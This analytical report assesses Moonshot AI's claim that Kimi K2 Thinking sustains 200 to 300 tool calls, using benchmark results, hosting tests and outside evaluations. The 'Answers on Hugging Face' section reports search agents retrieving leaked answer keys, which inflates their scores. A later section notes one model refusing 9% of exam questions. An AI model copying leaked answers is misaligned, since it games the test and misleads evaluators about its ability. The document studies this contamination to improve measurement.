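Other models have since scored far above 60.2%. In July 2026, Moonshot AI reported 91.2% for Kimi K3, 90.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. LLM Reference tracks 41 scores, the highest of which is 92.1%, for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Moonshot allowed that model 500 steps and compressed the record of the run whenever it reached 200,000 tokens.

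K3 also did almost as well without context management. It scored 90.4% with a context window of one million tokens, so it found nearly all of its answers in a single unbroken context. That window allows about 3,300 tokens for each of 300 steps, nearly four times as many as K2 Thinking had. Moonshot reported only the score and not K3's step count on BrowseComp, so it is unclear whether K3 used that room for long searches or found the answers in fewer steps.

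## How far does the Humanity's Last Exam score support the claim?

K2 Thinking scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, but Moonshot limited each run to 120 steps. The score therefore can't be evidence that the model works for 200 to 300 steps. It is better evidence that K2 Thinking uses search and code well in shorter runs.

In the model card, Moonshot attributes its records on HLE and BrowseComp partly to stable tool use over 200 to 300 sequential calls. That explanation can't be right for HLE, where runs were limited to 120 steps. A run could exceed 200 calls by making several in one step, but no chain of dependent calls could be longer than 120.

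Moonshot also allowed 48,000 reasoning tokens per step, twice as many as on its search benchmarks. A model that used the full allowance at every step would fill the context window during its sixth step. These settings suit a model that makes a modest number of calls and reasons at length between them.

### The exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, published the exam in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. For one question, the solver has to say how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone on each side of a hummingbird's tail, embedded in the sheet of tissue where a tail muscle attaches.

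The organizers wanted questions that the models of the time could not answer. Their submission software tested each question on several models, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question qualified if at most one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this test and went on to human reviewers. The organizers also offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions.

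The exam's developers also tried to exclude questions that a quick web search could answer. After the release, they looked for questions that a model got right with search but wrong without it, checked these by hand, and removed any whose answers were easy to find. They used versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar, which were probably much worse at searching than K2 Thinking, so questions that K2 Thinking could look up in a few calls may well remain.

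About 14% of the questions include an image. Moonshot used the text-only part, which has 2,158 questions according to *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning by language models. Mathematics makes up 45% of them, while computer science and biology/medicine account for about 10% each. As on BrowseComp, o3-mini judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

### The scores

K2 Thinking scored slightly below GPT-5 and Grok-4 without tools, but above both with the same tools as on BrowseComp. The table shows the percentage of text-only questions each model answered correctly and the gain from tools in percentage points.

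| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | 23.9 | 44.9 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 26.3 | 41.7 | 15.4 |
| Grok-4 | 25.4 | 41.0 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 19.8 | 32.0 | 12.2 |
| K2 0905 | 7.9 | 21.7 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.8 | 20.3 | 0.5 |

The comparison with rivals is fairer on Humanity's Last Exam than on BrowseComp, because Moonshot itself tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools, under the same conditions as K2 Thinking. Grok-4's 41.0% comes from xAI's launch; it scored 38.6% in Moonshot's test. Moonshot's harness may still have suited K2 Thinking best.

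K2 Thinking leads GPT-5 by 3.2 points, or about 70 questions. A score near 45% on 2,158 questions has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the lead is about 2.1 standard errors of the difference if the two results are independent. That is probably slightly more than chance would explain.

It also matters which part of the exam a score covers. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that people often mix scores for the full exam with scores for the text-only part. OpenAI's official score for GPT-5 with tools on the full exam is 35.2%. Comparing it with K2 Thinking's text-only score of 44.9% would make K2 Thinking's lead look three times as large as it is when both scores are text-only.

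### What did the tools add?

Tools raised K2 Thinking's score by 21 points, or about 450 questions, the largest gain of any model in the table. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained almost nothing in the same harness, so access to tools isn't enough. A model also has to call them at the right times and use the results well, as K2 Thinking evidently did.

K2 0905 gained 13.8 points from tools, although it doesn't write out long reasoning before it acts. K2 Thinking led it by 16 points without tools and by 23.2 points with them, so about two-thirds of its lead was already there without tools.

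Some of the 21-point gain with tools may come from longer thinking. Without tools, Moonshot AI limited K2 Thinking to 96,000 thinking tokens per question. With tools, the model could keep reasoning until it filled the context window, which is about 2.7 times that limit. Testing the model without tools but with the larger allowance would show how much this mattered.

The score also doesn't show whether the model looked up a fact, did a calculation or carried out a long investigation. The hummingbird question might take one search and one anatomy paper. Another sample question asks for which of five classes of graph a particular random process always settles into a uniform distribution. A short program, run in a single call, could test small graphs of each class and rule out some of the wrong choices. Other problems might take dozens of calls, like the 23-call mathematics demonstration from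 the launch. Moonshot hasn't said how the number of calls varied across the 450 extra answers.

Papers disagree about how much searching matters on this exam. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a paper on combining several runs of a search agent, says retrieval plays only a minor role, because the questions often need expert reasoning that no web page supplies. But Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found that web search roughly tripled the HLE score of Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. The difference may come from what a model already knows and how good its search tool is.

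Runs on HLE may usually be short. Wang and colleagues tested Tongyi DeepResearch on 149 medical questions from the exam. Its runs averaged 14 turns, far below Moonshot's limit of 120 steps, yet web search still raised its score from 15.4% to 24.8%. Feng and colleagues found that context management had only a small effect on HLE, which is also consistent with short runs.

None of this shows how long K2 Thinking's runs were. The model was trained to think and search for longer than most models, and some of its runs may have reached step 120, but a gain of 21 points doesn't require runs that long.

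### Eight runs at once

Moonshot also lists a score of 51.0% for K2 Thinking in "heavy mode". Eight copies of the model attempt the same question in parallel, and the model then reviews all eight outputs and writes a final answer. Running copies in parallel increases the total number of tool calls without making any one sequence longer. If each copy made 30 calls, the total would be 240, but no sequence would be longer than 30.

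Combining parallel runs helps other models about as much as it helps K2 Thinking. *Beyond Confidence* reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 25.6% on HLE in a single run and between 31.2% and 32.5% with three ways of combining several runs. That is a gain of six to seven points, compared with 6.1 for K2 Thinking. At least one run ended in the right answer on 49.0% of the questions, so the score would have been that high if the right run could always be recognized.

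Heavy mode exploits this variation between runs. Its score is no evidence that a single run would improve if it continued for longer.

The comparison with GPT-5 in heavy mode, at 42.0%, is also doubtful. Moonshot took that figure from OpenAI's results for GPT-5 Pro. The other official GPT-5 scores that Moonshot quotes cover the full exam, so this one probably does too. Grok-4's heavy score of 50.7% is a better comparison, but K2 Thinking leads it by only 0.3 points, which is far too small a difference to be meaningful.

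### Answers on Hugging Face

The official copy of the exam on Hugging Face is behind an access gate, but other users have uploaded copies without one, and a search agent can find the answers in those.

To its credit, Moonshot blocked Hugging Face for the reported score of 44.9% and disclosed that K2 Thinking scored 51.3% with access to the site. That 6.4-point gain is slightly larger than the gain from running eight copies of the model.

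A gain of 6.4 points is about 138 questions. K2 Thinking probably found more answers than that, since some would have been to questions it could solve anyway. If it normally solves 44.9% of the questions and always copies an answer that it finds, the answers it found must have covered about

6.4 / (1 − 0.449) ≈ 11.6%

of the exam, or some 250 questions.

That would be far more than in Han and colleagues' tests. They ran three Perplexity agents on the whole exam, and each retrieved a copy from Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions. Accuracy on those questions was more than 10 points higher than on the rest for one agent and about 20 points higher for another. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and retested the agents on them. Accuracy on the affected questions fell by roughly 15 points across the benchmarks they tested. A drop of that size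 on 3.4% of the exam would change the total score by only about half a point.

K2 Thinking's larger gain may have come from searching more, which would have given it more chances to find a leaked copy. Moonshot's browser could also be the cause. Han and colleagues found that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, and suspected that the agents' tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. Moonshot's tools may have been able to read them.

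To look for leaks beyond Hugging Face, Han and colleagues also restricted the Perplexity agents to web pages dated before the exam's release. Scores fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research, but stayed well above those without any search. Much of the help from search was therefore legitimate, while some of it came from newer pages, which can include copies and discussions of the questions. (The date filter was imperfect, because it depended on what each page recorded about itself.)

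Tongyi DeepResearch found both the question and its answer online for only three of Wang and colleagues' 149 medical questions. It got all three right, so those leaks added at most two points to its score. The researchers' higher estimate of up to four points matches the difference between the score on all 149 questions, 24.8%, and the score on the 77 for which no suspicious page appeared, 20.8%, but those 77 questions may also have been harder.

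Leaks outside Hugging Face could plausibly account for zero to a few points of K2 Thinking's 44.9%. A few points would be enough to erase its lead over GPT-5, unless GPT-5 benefited equally in Moonshot's test. But leaks would explain at most a small part of the 21-point gain from tools.

Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on benchmarks designed for search, such as BrowseComp, instead of exams like this one.

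### Wrong answers in the key

Errors in the exam's reference answers have the opposite effect, because a model gets no credit for the right answer. Selecting questions that models failed made such errors more common. Suppose that the 70,000 attempts were all separate questions and that 5% had a wrong reference answer. The models would have "failed" nearly all of these, so about 3,500 of them would be among the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, raising the error rate from 5% to 27%. The reviewers will have caught some, but they didn't have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

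FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for scientific research, used one of its agents and independent experts to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

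Phan and colleagues responded with their own review, which used several experts and let the question authors reply to objections. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a subset on biology, chemistry and health, and the review estimated a rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam. Counting every question to which even one expert objected would have raised the 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. So some of the dispute is about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

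*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough revision of the exam. The team, mostly from Alibaba, confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. On the text-only questions, the corrections raised the scores of seven models by 7.8 to 11.5 points. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 24.9% to 36.4%.

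Zhai and colleagues didn't test K2 Thinking, but the model's score of 44.9% probably understates how many questions it answered correctly, perhaps by a similar amount. The corrected key may be biased towards answers that AI models tend to give, because the team used models to help find errors and check repairs, although human experts made the final decisions.

Errors in the answer key can also change the ranking of models. The corrections raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 3.7 points more than Gemini 3 Pro's, a difference larger than K2 Thinking's lead over GPT-5. Longer runs don't solve the problem, because a model that researches a question more carefully is more likely to lose the point when the reference answer is wrong.

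The known errors in the answer key could help detect copying, though. A model that copies the key will always match its wrong answers, which a model that works out its own answers should rarely do. Moonshot could compare K2 Thinking's answers to these questions with and without access to Hugging Face.

### Scores in late 2026

By 2026, the best models scored higher without tools than K2 Thinking had with them. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page summarizing Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Anthropic allowed each tool-assisted run up to three million tokens and compressed the run's record every 50,000 tokens. Runs could therefore be very long, but tools added only 7.9 points, less than half as much as they added for K2 Thinking.

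Anthropic also took stricter precautions against leaks than Moonshot had described. It blocked known sources that discuss the exam, had another model review every transcript for answers taken from such sources, and counted the confirmed cases as wrong.

DeepLearning.AI reports in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, scored 53% on the exam in a test by the company Artificial Analysis, even though it refused 9% of the questions.

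In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 37%. This doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro is weaker than K2 Thinking was a year earlier, because the questions differ and the models apparently had no tools. (Artificial Analysis mentions a code tool for its physics test but none for this one.)

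Half of the HLE-Diamond questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half, but only 58% and 50% on the knowledge half. If that pattern holds for other models, tools would now help most by finding facts the model doesn't know, which may take only a few calls per fact.

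## What have outside tests found about long runs?

Outside groups have mostly tested K2 Thinking's general ability. None appears to have published how many steps the model's runs took or its solve rate by step. Low interest may be one reason. In December 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted that K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads a month after release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point. The closest test of K2 Thinking itself is a long business simulation, and the best step-by-step data come from a successor, Kimi K2.6.

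Step counts can also mislead, both because errors lengthen runs and because many steps may change nothing outside the agent. In the main example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent took 98 actions, but only two had any outside effect. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

### Customer service and token counts

Artificial Analysis published its results on 7 November 2025, the day after the release. K2 Thinking scored 93% on τ²-Bench Telecom, a test in which the model acts as a customer service agent with access to tools. That was the highest score the company had measured on it. The next best models, GPT-5 Codex and MiniMax-M2, scored 87%, according to *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*.

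To score 93% on such a test, a model must choose the right tools and fill in their inputs correctly. But the test provides little evidence that K2 Thinking can make 200 to 300 calls without human intervention, because a second model plays the customer and keeps supplying new information, and Artificial Analysis didn't report the number of calls. On Terminal-Bench Hard, where an agent works through a command line, K2 Thinking ranked only sixth.

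K2 Thinking also used 140 million tokens on the company's Intelligence Index, more than any model before it and about twice as many as GPT-5 and 2.5 times as many as DeepSeek-V3.2. This mostly confirms that the model reasons at length. It isn't evidence of long sequences of tool calls either, since only two of the index's ten tests, Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom, are agent tasks.

In the same tests, Moonshot's standard service produced about 8 tokens a second and its more expensive "turbo" service about 50. On the standard service, a run of 300 steps with 500 written tokens per step would take more than five hours, not counting the time the tools take to run. Any test with a time limit therefore partly measures the speed of the service.

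### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, measures the length of tasks in human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

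METR added K2 Thinking to its time-horizon estimates on 19 November 2025. According to second-hand reports, METR ran the model through the hosting company Novita AI and estimated its time horizon at about 58 minutes for 50% success and about 12 minutes for 80%. The following estimates for other models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which lists results from the original method, used for K2 Thinking, alongside newer results.

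| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 110–1,268 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | 81–411 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 122 | 59–252 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 68–281 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 56 | 28–94 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 had almost the same horizon as that reported for K2 Thinking. If the uncertainty was similar too, K2 Thinking's interval would run from about 30 minutes to just over 90 minutes. That would overlap with the intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but K2 Thinking's central estimate is less than half of theirs.

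A forum analysis of METR's data supports the second-hand figures. *louismegatron's Shortform* calculates how many independent attempts K2 Thinking would need to match one attempt by a US model on tasks that the US model solves half the time. K2 Thinking would need two attempts to match GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and more than two to match Claude Opus 4.5. A curve through success rates of 50% at 58 minutes and 80% at 12 minutes gives K2 Thinking a 28% chance on a 173-minute task, so at least one of two attempts would succeed about 48% of the time. On a 289-minute task, the curve gives 20%, and K2 Thinking would need three attempts to get close to 50%.

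However, another user objected that repeated attempts are not independent, and louismegatron then looked at the results task by task. K2 Thinking almost always failed on tasks beyond a certain length, so more attempts would not have helped it much there. The two US models sometimes succeeded on those tasks.

METR warns that the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work alone. A task that takes a person an hour might take an agent 15 calls or 300. Agents often need fewer actions than people because they can write a program in one go and have less to look up. So a horizon of 58 minutes doesn't show whether the model can make 300 calls in a row.

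METR's tests do help show whether long work leads to success, which is a different part of the claim. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the work. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Such tasks are close to the demanding meaning of "sequential", in which later calls depend on earlier results. K2 Thinking was apparently well behind the best US models of the same month on this kind of work.

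The size of that gap is uncertain, partly because METR's software affects the results. When METR moved its original tasks from its own harness to one called Inspect, its estimate rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell from 94 to 78 for OpenAI's o3. Much of this may be due to chance, since METR found a statistically significant difference in task scores only for o3 and the older GPT-4o, both of which did better in the old harness. METR did not re-estimate K2 Thinking in *Time Horizon 1.1*.

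### Why did CAISI get 56.2% where Moonshot got 71.3%?

CAISI concluded that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1". Three of CAISI's tests required the model to act as an agent. Two were cyber tests, in which the model had to find or exploit security flaws, and the third was SWE-bench Verified, in which it had to fix real problems in open-source software. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

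| Test | K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 50.5 | 36.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 56.2 | 54.8 | 63.0 |

"Modest" fairly describes the second and third rows but not the first, where K2 Thinking led by almost 14 points. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, so K2 Thinking's 1.4-point lead over DeepSeek V3.1 could easily be chance.

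Moonshot had reported 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified in its own harness, 15.1 points more than CAISI measured. *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* gives GPT-5 74.9% on the same benchmark, 11.9 points more than CAISI measured. CAISI's set-up evidently produced lower scores for both models, and only about three points of the gap are specific to K2 Thinking, so Moonshot didn't necessarily inflate its score.

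Harnesses can cause such gaps in several ways. They determine which tools the model has for searching and editing files, how much it can write, when it has to stop, and how much of each tool's output it sees. Suppose a model changes a program and runs its tests, which print 6,000 lines with the one failure at the end. If the harness passes on the last 200 lines, the model can see the failure and correct its mistake. The same model sees only passing tests if it gets the first 200 lines instead, so it submits a broken fix, and its run is shorter and fails.

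CAISI's results are good evidence of how K2 Thinking ranks against other models in one harness, but only weak evidence of the highest score it can reach. CAISI did not publish run lengths, so it's unclear whether the model failed early or late.

The testing company Vals AI ranked K2 Thinking 30th of 37 models on SWE-bench and 24th of 46 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, both of which test agent tasks. Such ranks fall as newer models join the list. The model scored 51.0% on the company's combined index, plus or minus two points.

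Vals AI's settings may have lowered K2 Thinking's scores. Vals AI set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0.6, while Moonshot AI later required 1.0. It also capped the model's output at 32,000 tokens. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot blames wrong settings of this kind for a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported since K2 Thinking's release.

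### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench, a test from Andon Labs, comes closer to the claim about long runs. An agent manages a simulated vending machine business for about a year and is scored on its net worth. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that the individual decisions are simple but runs exceed 20 million tokens. That is about 76 times K2 Thinking's context window, so the model has to keep working long after most of its early record is gone.

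Diakov reports in *Kimi K2 Model Takes Lead on Vending-Bench as Top Open-Source Performer* that K2 Thinking earned the highest average net worth of any open model, finishing above the human baseline but behind Grok 4. This is the best outside evidence that the model can keep to a goal over a very long run, because an agent that forgot what it was doing would stop reordering stock or run out of money.

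The result supports Moonshot's claim about focus better than its claim about benefit. Diakov says K2 Thinking's net worth rose and then levelled off, so the later part of the simulated year seems to have added little. Running such a business also involves repeating similar decisions, whereas a hard web search or software repair can depend on a detail from 150 steps earlier. Diakov doesn't say how many calls the model made.

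Andon Labs first ran K2 Thinking through another company's service, where it did about as well as other open models. Someone suggested that tool calling would work better through Moonshot's own service, so Andon Labs repeated the test there, and K2 Thinking took the lead.

### What did Kimi K2.6 do with 300 steps?

The only published results that track a Kimi model's solve rate by step up to 300 steps appear to be for K2.6. In *DeskCraft*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents 386 standard tasks in desktop programs such as Blender (3D graphics) and Kdenlive (video editing). At each step, the model receives a screenshot and then clicks, types or scrolls. The run ends when the model declares the task done or impossible, or reaches the step limit. Software then checks the finished files.

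In one experiment, the researchers allowed K2.6 up to 300 steps and recorded when it completed each task.

| By step | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 25 | 17.0% |
| 100 | 34.3% |
| 150 | 34.9% |
| 181 | 35.7% |
| 300 | 35.7% |

K2.6 had achieved 96% of its successes by step 100. The other 200 steps of the allowance added 1.4 points, and it solved nothing after step 200. (Wang and colleagues put the gain after step 100 at 13 tasks, which doesn't fit their percentages: 1.4% of 386 is five or six. Even 13 tasks would be only 3.4 points.)

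Starting again helped K2.6 far more than continuing. On a representative subset of the standard tasks, it solved 28.7% in a single attempt and 45.6% at least once in six attempts. Six attempts can cost more than one long run, and someone has to identify the successful one. Still, the 17-point gain suggests that many failed runs had gone wrong in a way that a fresh start might fix but more steps wouldn't.

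K2.6 took more steps on harder tasks and failed more often. On the middle level, where tasks typically require two to four dependent operations, it solved 41.0% and averaged 48.8 steps. On the hardest level, where tasks are complete workflows with several connected parts, it solved 21.6% and averaged 77.7 steps.

This experiment doesn't refute the claim for K2 Thinking, for several reasons:

- K2 Thinking accepts only text, so it couldn't have taken this test at all. K2.6 is a later model with different training.
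- A desktop step is small. Opening a menu and choosing a setting can take three clicks, while one search call can return ten web pages.
- A wrong click can damage the file the model is working on, and the damage stays until the model notices and undoes it. A bad search leaves the web as it was.
- Wang and colleagues don't report how many runs were still going after step 200. If K2.6 had already ended nearly all of them, the flat end of the curve reflects its decisions to stop and not a failure to use late steps.

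Still, it shows that a Kimi model can score almost the same with a limit of 100 steps as with a limit of 300.

On some web tasks, though, a stronger and later model kept benefiting from a second hundred steps. *Odysseys* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 200 hard web tasks, and the share it completed perfectly rose from 44.5% at step 100 to 59.5% at step 150 and 76.5% at step 200. The share was still rising when the test reached its 200-step limit, which cut off 14.5% of runs. The model's efficiency score was 1.06% with a limit of 100 steps and 1.08% with a limit of 200, which also gave no sign that its work was getting worse.

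### Long runs with little to show for them

A third test of later models measured partial progress as well as success. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 command-line tasks, such as reproducing a scientific result or repairing a broken data pipeline. Each task has several graded parts, and its score is their weighted average, from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a task as solved if it scored 0.95 or above. They generally gave each run 90 minutes. An "episode" in the table is one turn of the agent.

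| Model | Average episodes per task | Tasks solved (of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 197 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 208 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 183 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 188 | 0 |
| Hy3 (Tencent) | 435 | 1 |

The length of a run was a poor predictor of success. K2.6 worked for almost as many turns as Grok 4.5 but solved no tasks, while Hy3 took more than twice as many and solved one. Runs of around 200 turns had become ordinary by mid-2026, when the average across all 17 models was 239.

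Some of K2.6's long runs made progress without fully succeeding. Its average score was 0.25, but five runs ended between 0.75 and 0.95, including one at 0.94 on a task about testing a program with generated inputs. Pass-or-fail grading would have counted those five runs the same as ones that made no progress.

But K2.6 was bad at deciding when to stop. In the runs it chose to end without solving the task, it had earned an average of only 0.11. K2.7 Code, a coding model that Moonshot released in June 2026, had reached 0.51 by the time it stopped. Moonshot advertised K2 Thinking as persistent, but K2.6, a newer model from the same family, gave up early in these runs.

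Across all models, 79% of unsolved runs ended because time ran out while the agent was still working. Li and colleagues conclude that the models could take many correct actions in a row but could not turn them into a finished product in time. Slow hosting makes timeouts more likely, and K2.6 took about 30 seconds per turn, compared with about 21 for GPT-5.5.

### How the host affects a long run

Because anyone can serve an open model, many companies have hosted K2 Thinking, and they don't all run it equally well. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures the differences by sending 4,000 requests to each provider and comparing the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases and whether each call has the inputs that the tool's description requires.

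The following results are for K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025. The last column applies each provider's error rate to a run of 200 calls.

| Provider | Requests answered with a tool call | Valid calls | Expected malformed calls in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 100% | 0 |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% | 0 |
| Novita AI | 1,778 | 96.5% | 7 |
| Google Vertex | 1,945 | 85.8% | 28 |
| Together | 1,893 | 84.6% | 31 |
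| Chutes | 3,657 | 83.0% | 34 |

A run can continue after a malformed call, because the harness can return an error message and the model can try again. But the failed call uses up a step and stays in the record, where it can lead to more mistakes.

When hosted on Chutes, the model called a tool in response to 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, nearly twice as many as on Moonshot's service. A run on Chutes could therefore contain far more calls even if the model were no more capable.

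The other measure, agreement on when to call a tool, allows for randomness. Moonshot's own service scored only 76% on average when compared with its earlier replies, so the company accepts anything above 73%. METR's private tasks require a host that doesn't keep the data, which narrows the choice, and METR reportedly used Novita AI. Novita scored 72.2%, just below the threshold, four days before METR added its estimate. METR's estimate may therefore be somewhat too low, though nobody has measured by how much.

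A developer's account of one such problem explains how a host can break tool calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run the earlier K2 0905 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. At first only 218 calls came through correctly, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The developer found three causes:

1. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the text instead of starting a reply or a tool call.
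2. When an earlier message had no text, vLLM stored the empty text in a more complicated form, and the template then printed a piece of raw data into the prompt.
3. Each call carries an identifier in a set format. If an earlier call in the record had the wrong format, the model tended to copy it, and vLLM then discarded the new call even if everything else in it was correct.

The third fault is especially harmful in a long run because one bad identifier can spoil calls much later. Moonshot's service avoids this by rewriting all earlier identifiers before the model reads them.

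After the repairs, 1,007 of 1,325 calls (76%) were valid. Some of the invalid calls were for tools that appeared in the conversation's history but were no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the names of tools in the current request. The perfect score on Moonshot's service is therefore partly due to its software. If K2 Thinking behaves like K2 0905, the downloaded weights alone won't make 300 valid calls as reliably as the service does.

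Lost reasoning is harder to spot because every tool call can still be valid. If the developer's software drops the model's earlier reasoning between turns, the model may reinvestigate something it had already ruled out. After K2 Thinking's release, Moonshot AI began checking that developers return the reasoning with each request, but only on its own service.

Moonshot has a commercial interest in telling customers that rival hosts are worse, and its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) cites Andon Labs' repeated test to support that claim. But Fireworks also reached 100% valid calls, and the vLLM account describes specific faults that Moonshot and outside developers worked together to fix. The differences between hosts are real, and a poor result from an outside test could come from any of these differences.

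### Can K2 Thinking still be tested?

K2 Thinking can still be run, but not through the service that gave the best results. Moonshot AI discontinued the kimi-k2 series, including both versions of K2 Thinking, on 25 May 2026. The hosting company Baseten had already announced in its *Model API Deprecation Notice (Kimi K2 0905, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek v3.2)* that its shared service would end on 6 March, though it offered to run the weights for individual customers. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis still listed Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Novita AI as hosts.

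Moonshot is also retiring later Kimi models from its service. It removed K2.5 on 31 August 2026, according to Moonshot AI's *Platform Changelog*. K2.6 and K2.7 Code closed to new users on 31 October, and TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models* reports that Moonshot plans to retire them at the end of December. That leaves little time to repeat the 300-step DeskCraft experiment on Moonshot's own service.

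Because K2 Thinking's weights are public, people can test the model for as long as someone keeps a copy of them. Moonshot published half of the Vendor Verifier's requests with its own service's replies, so a tester with suitable hardware could first check their installation against those replies. If the installation calls tools in the same cases and produces valid calls, the tester can be fairly confident that later failures come from the model.

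Testers can no longer repeat Moonshot's BrowseComp test exactly, because web pages have changed and the answers have had another year to leak. BrowseComp-Plus avoids both problems with its fixed collection of documents. A tester could run K2 Thinking on it with a limit of 300 steps, log every call, and publish the solve rate by step.
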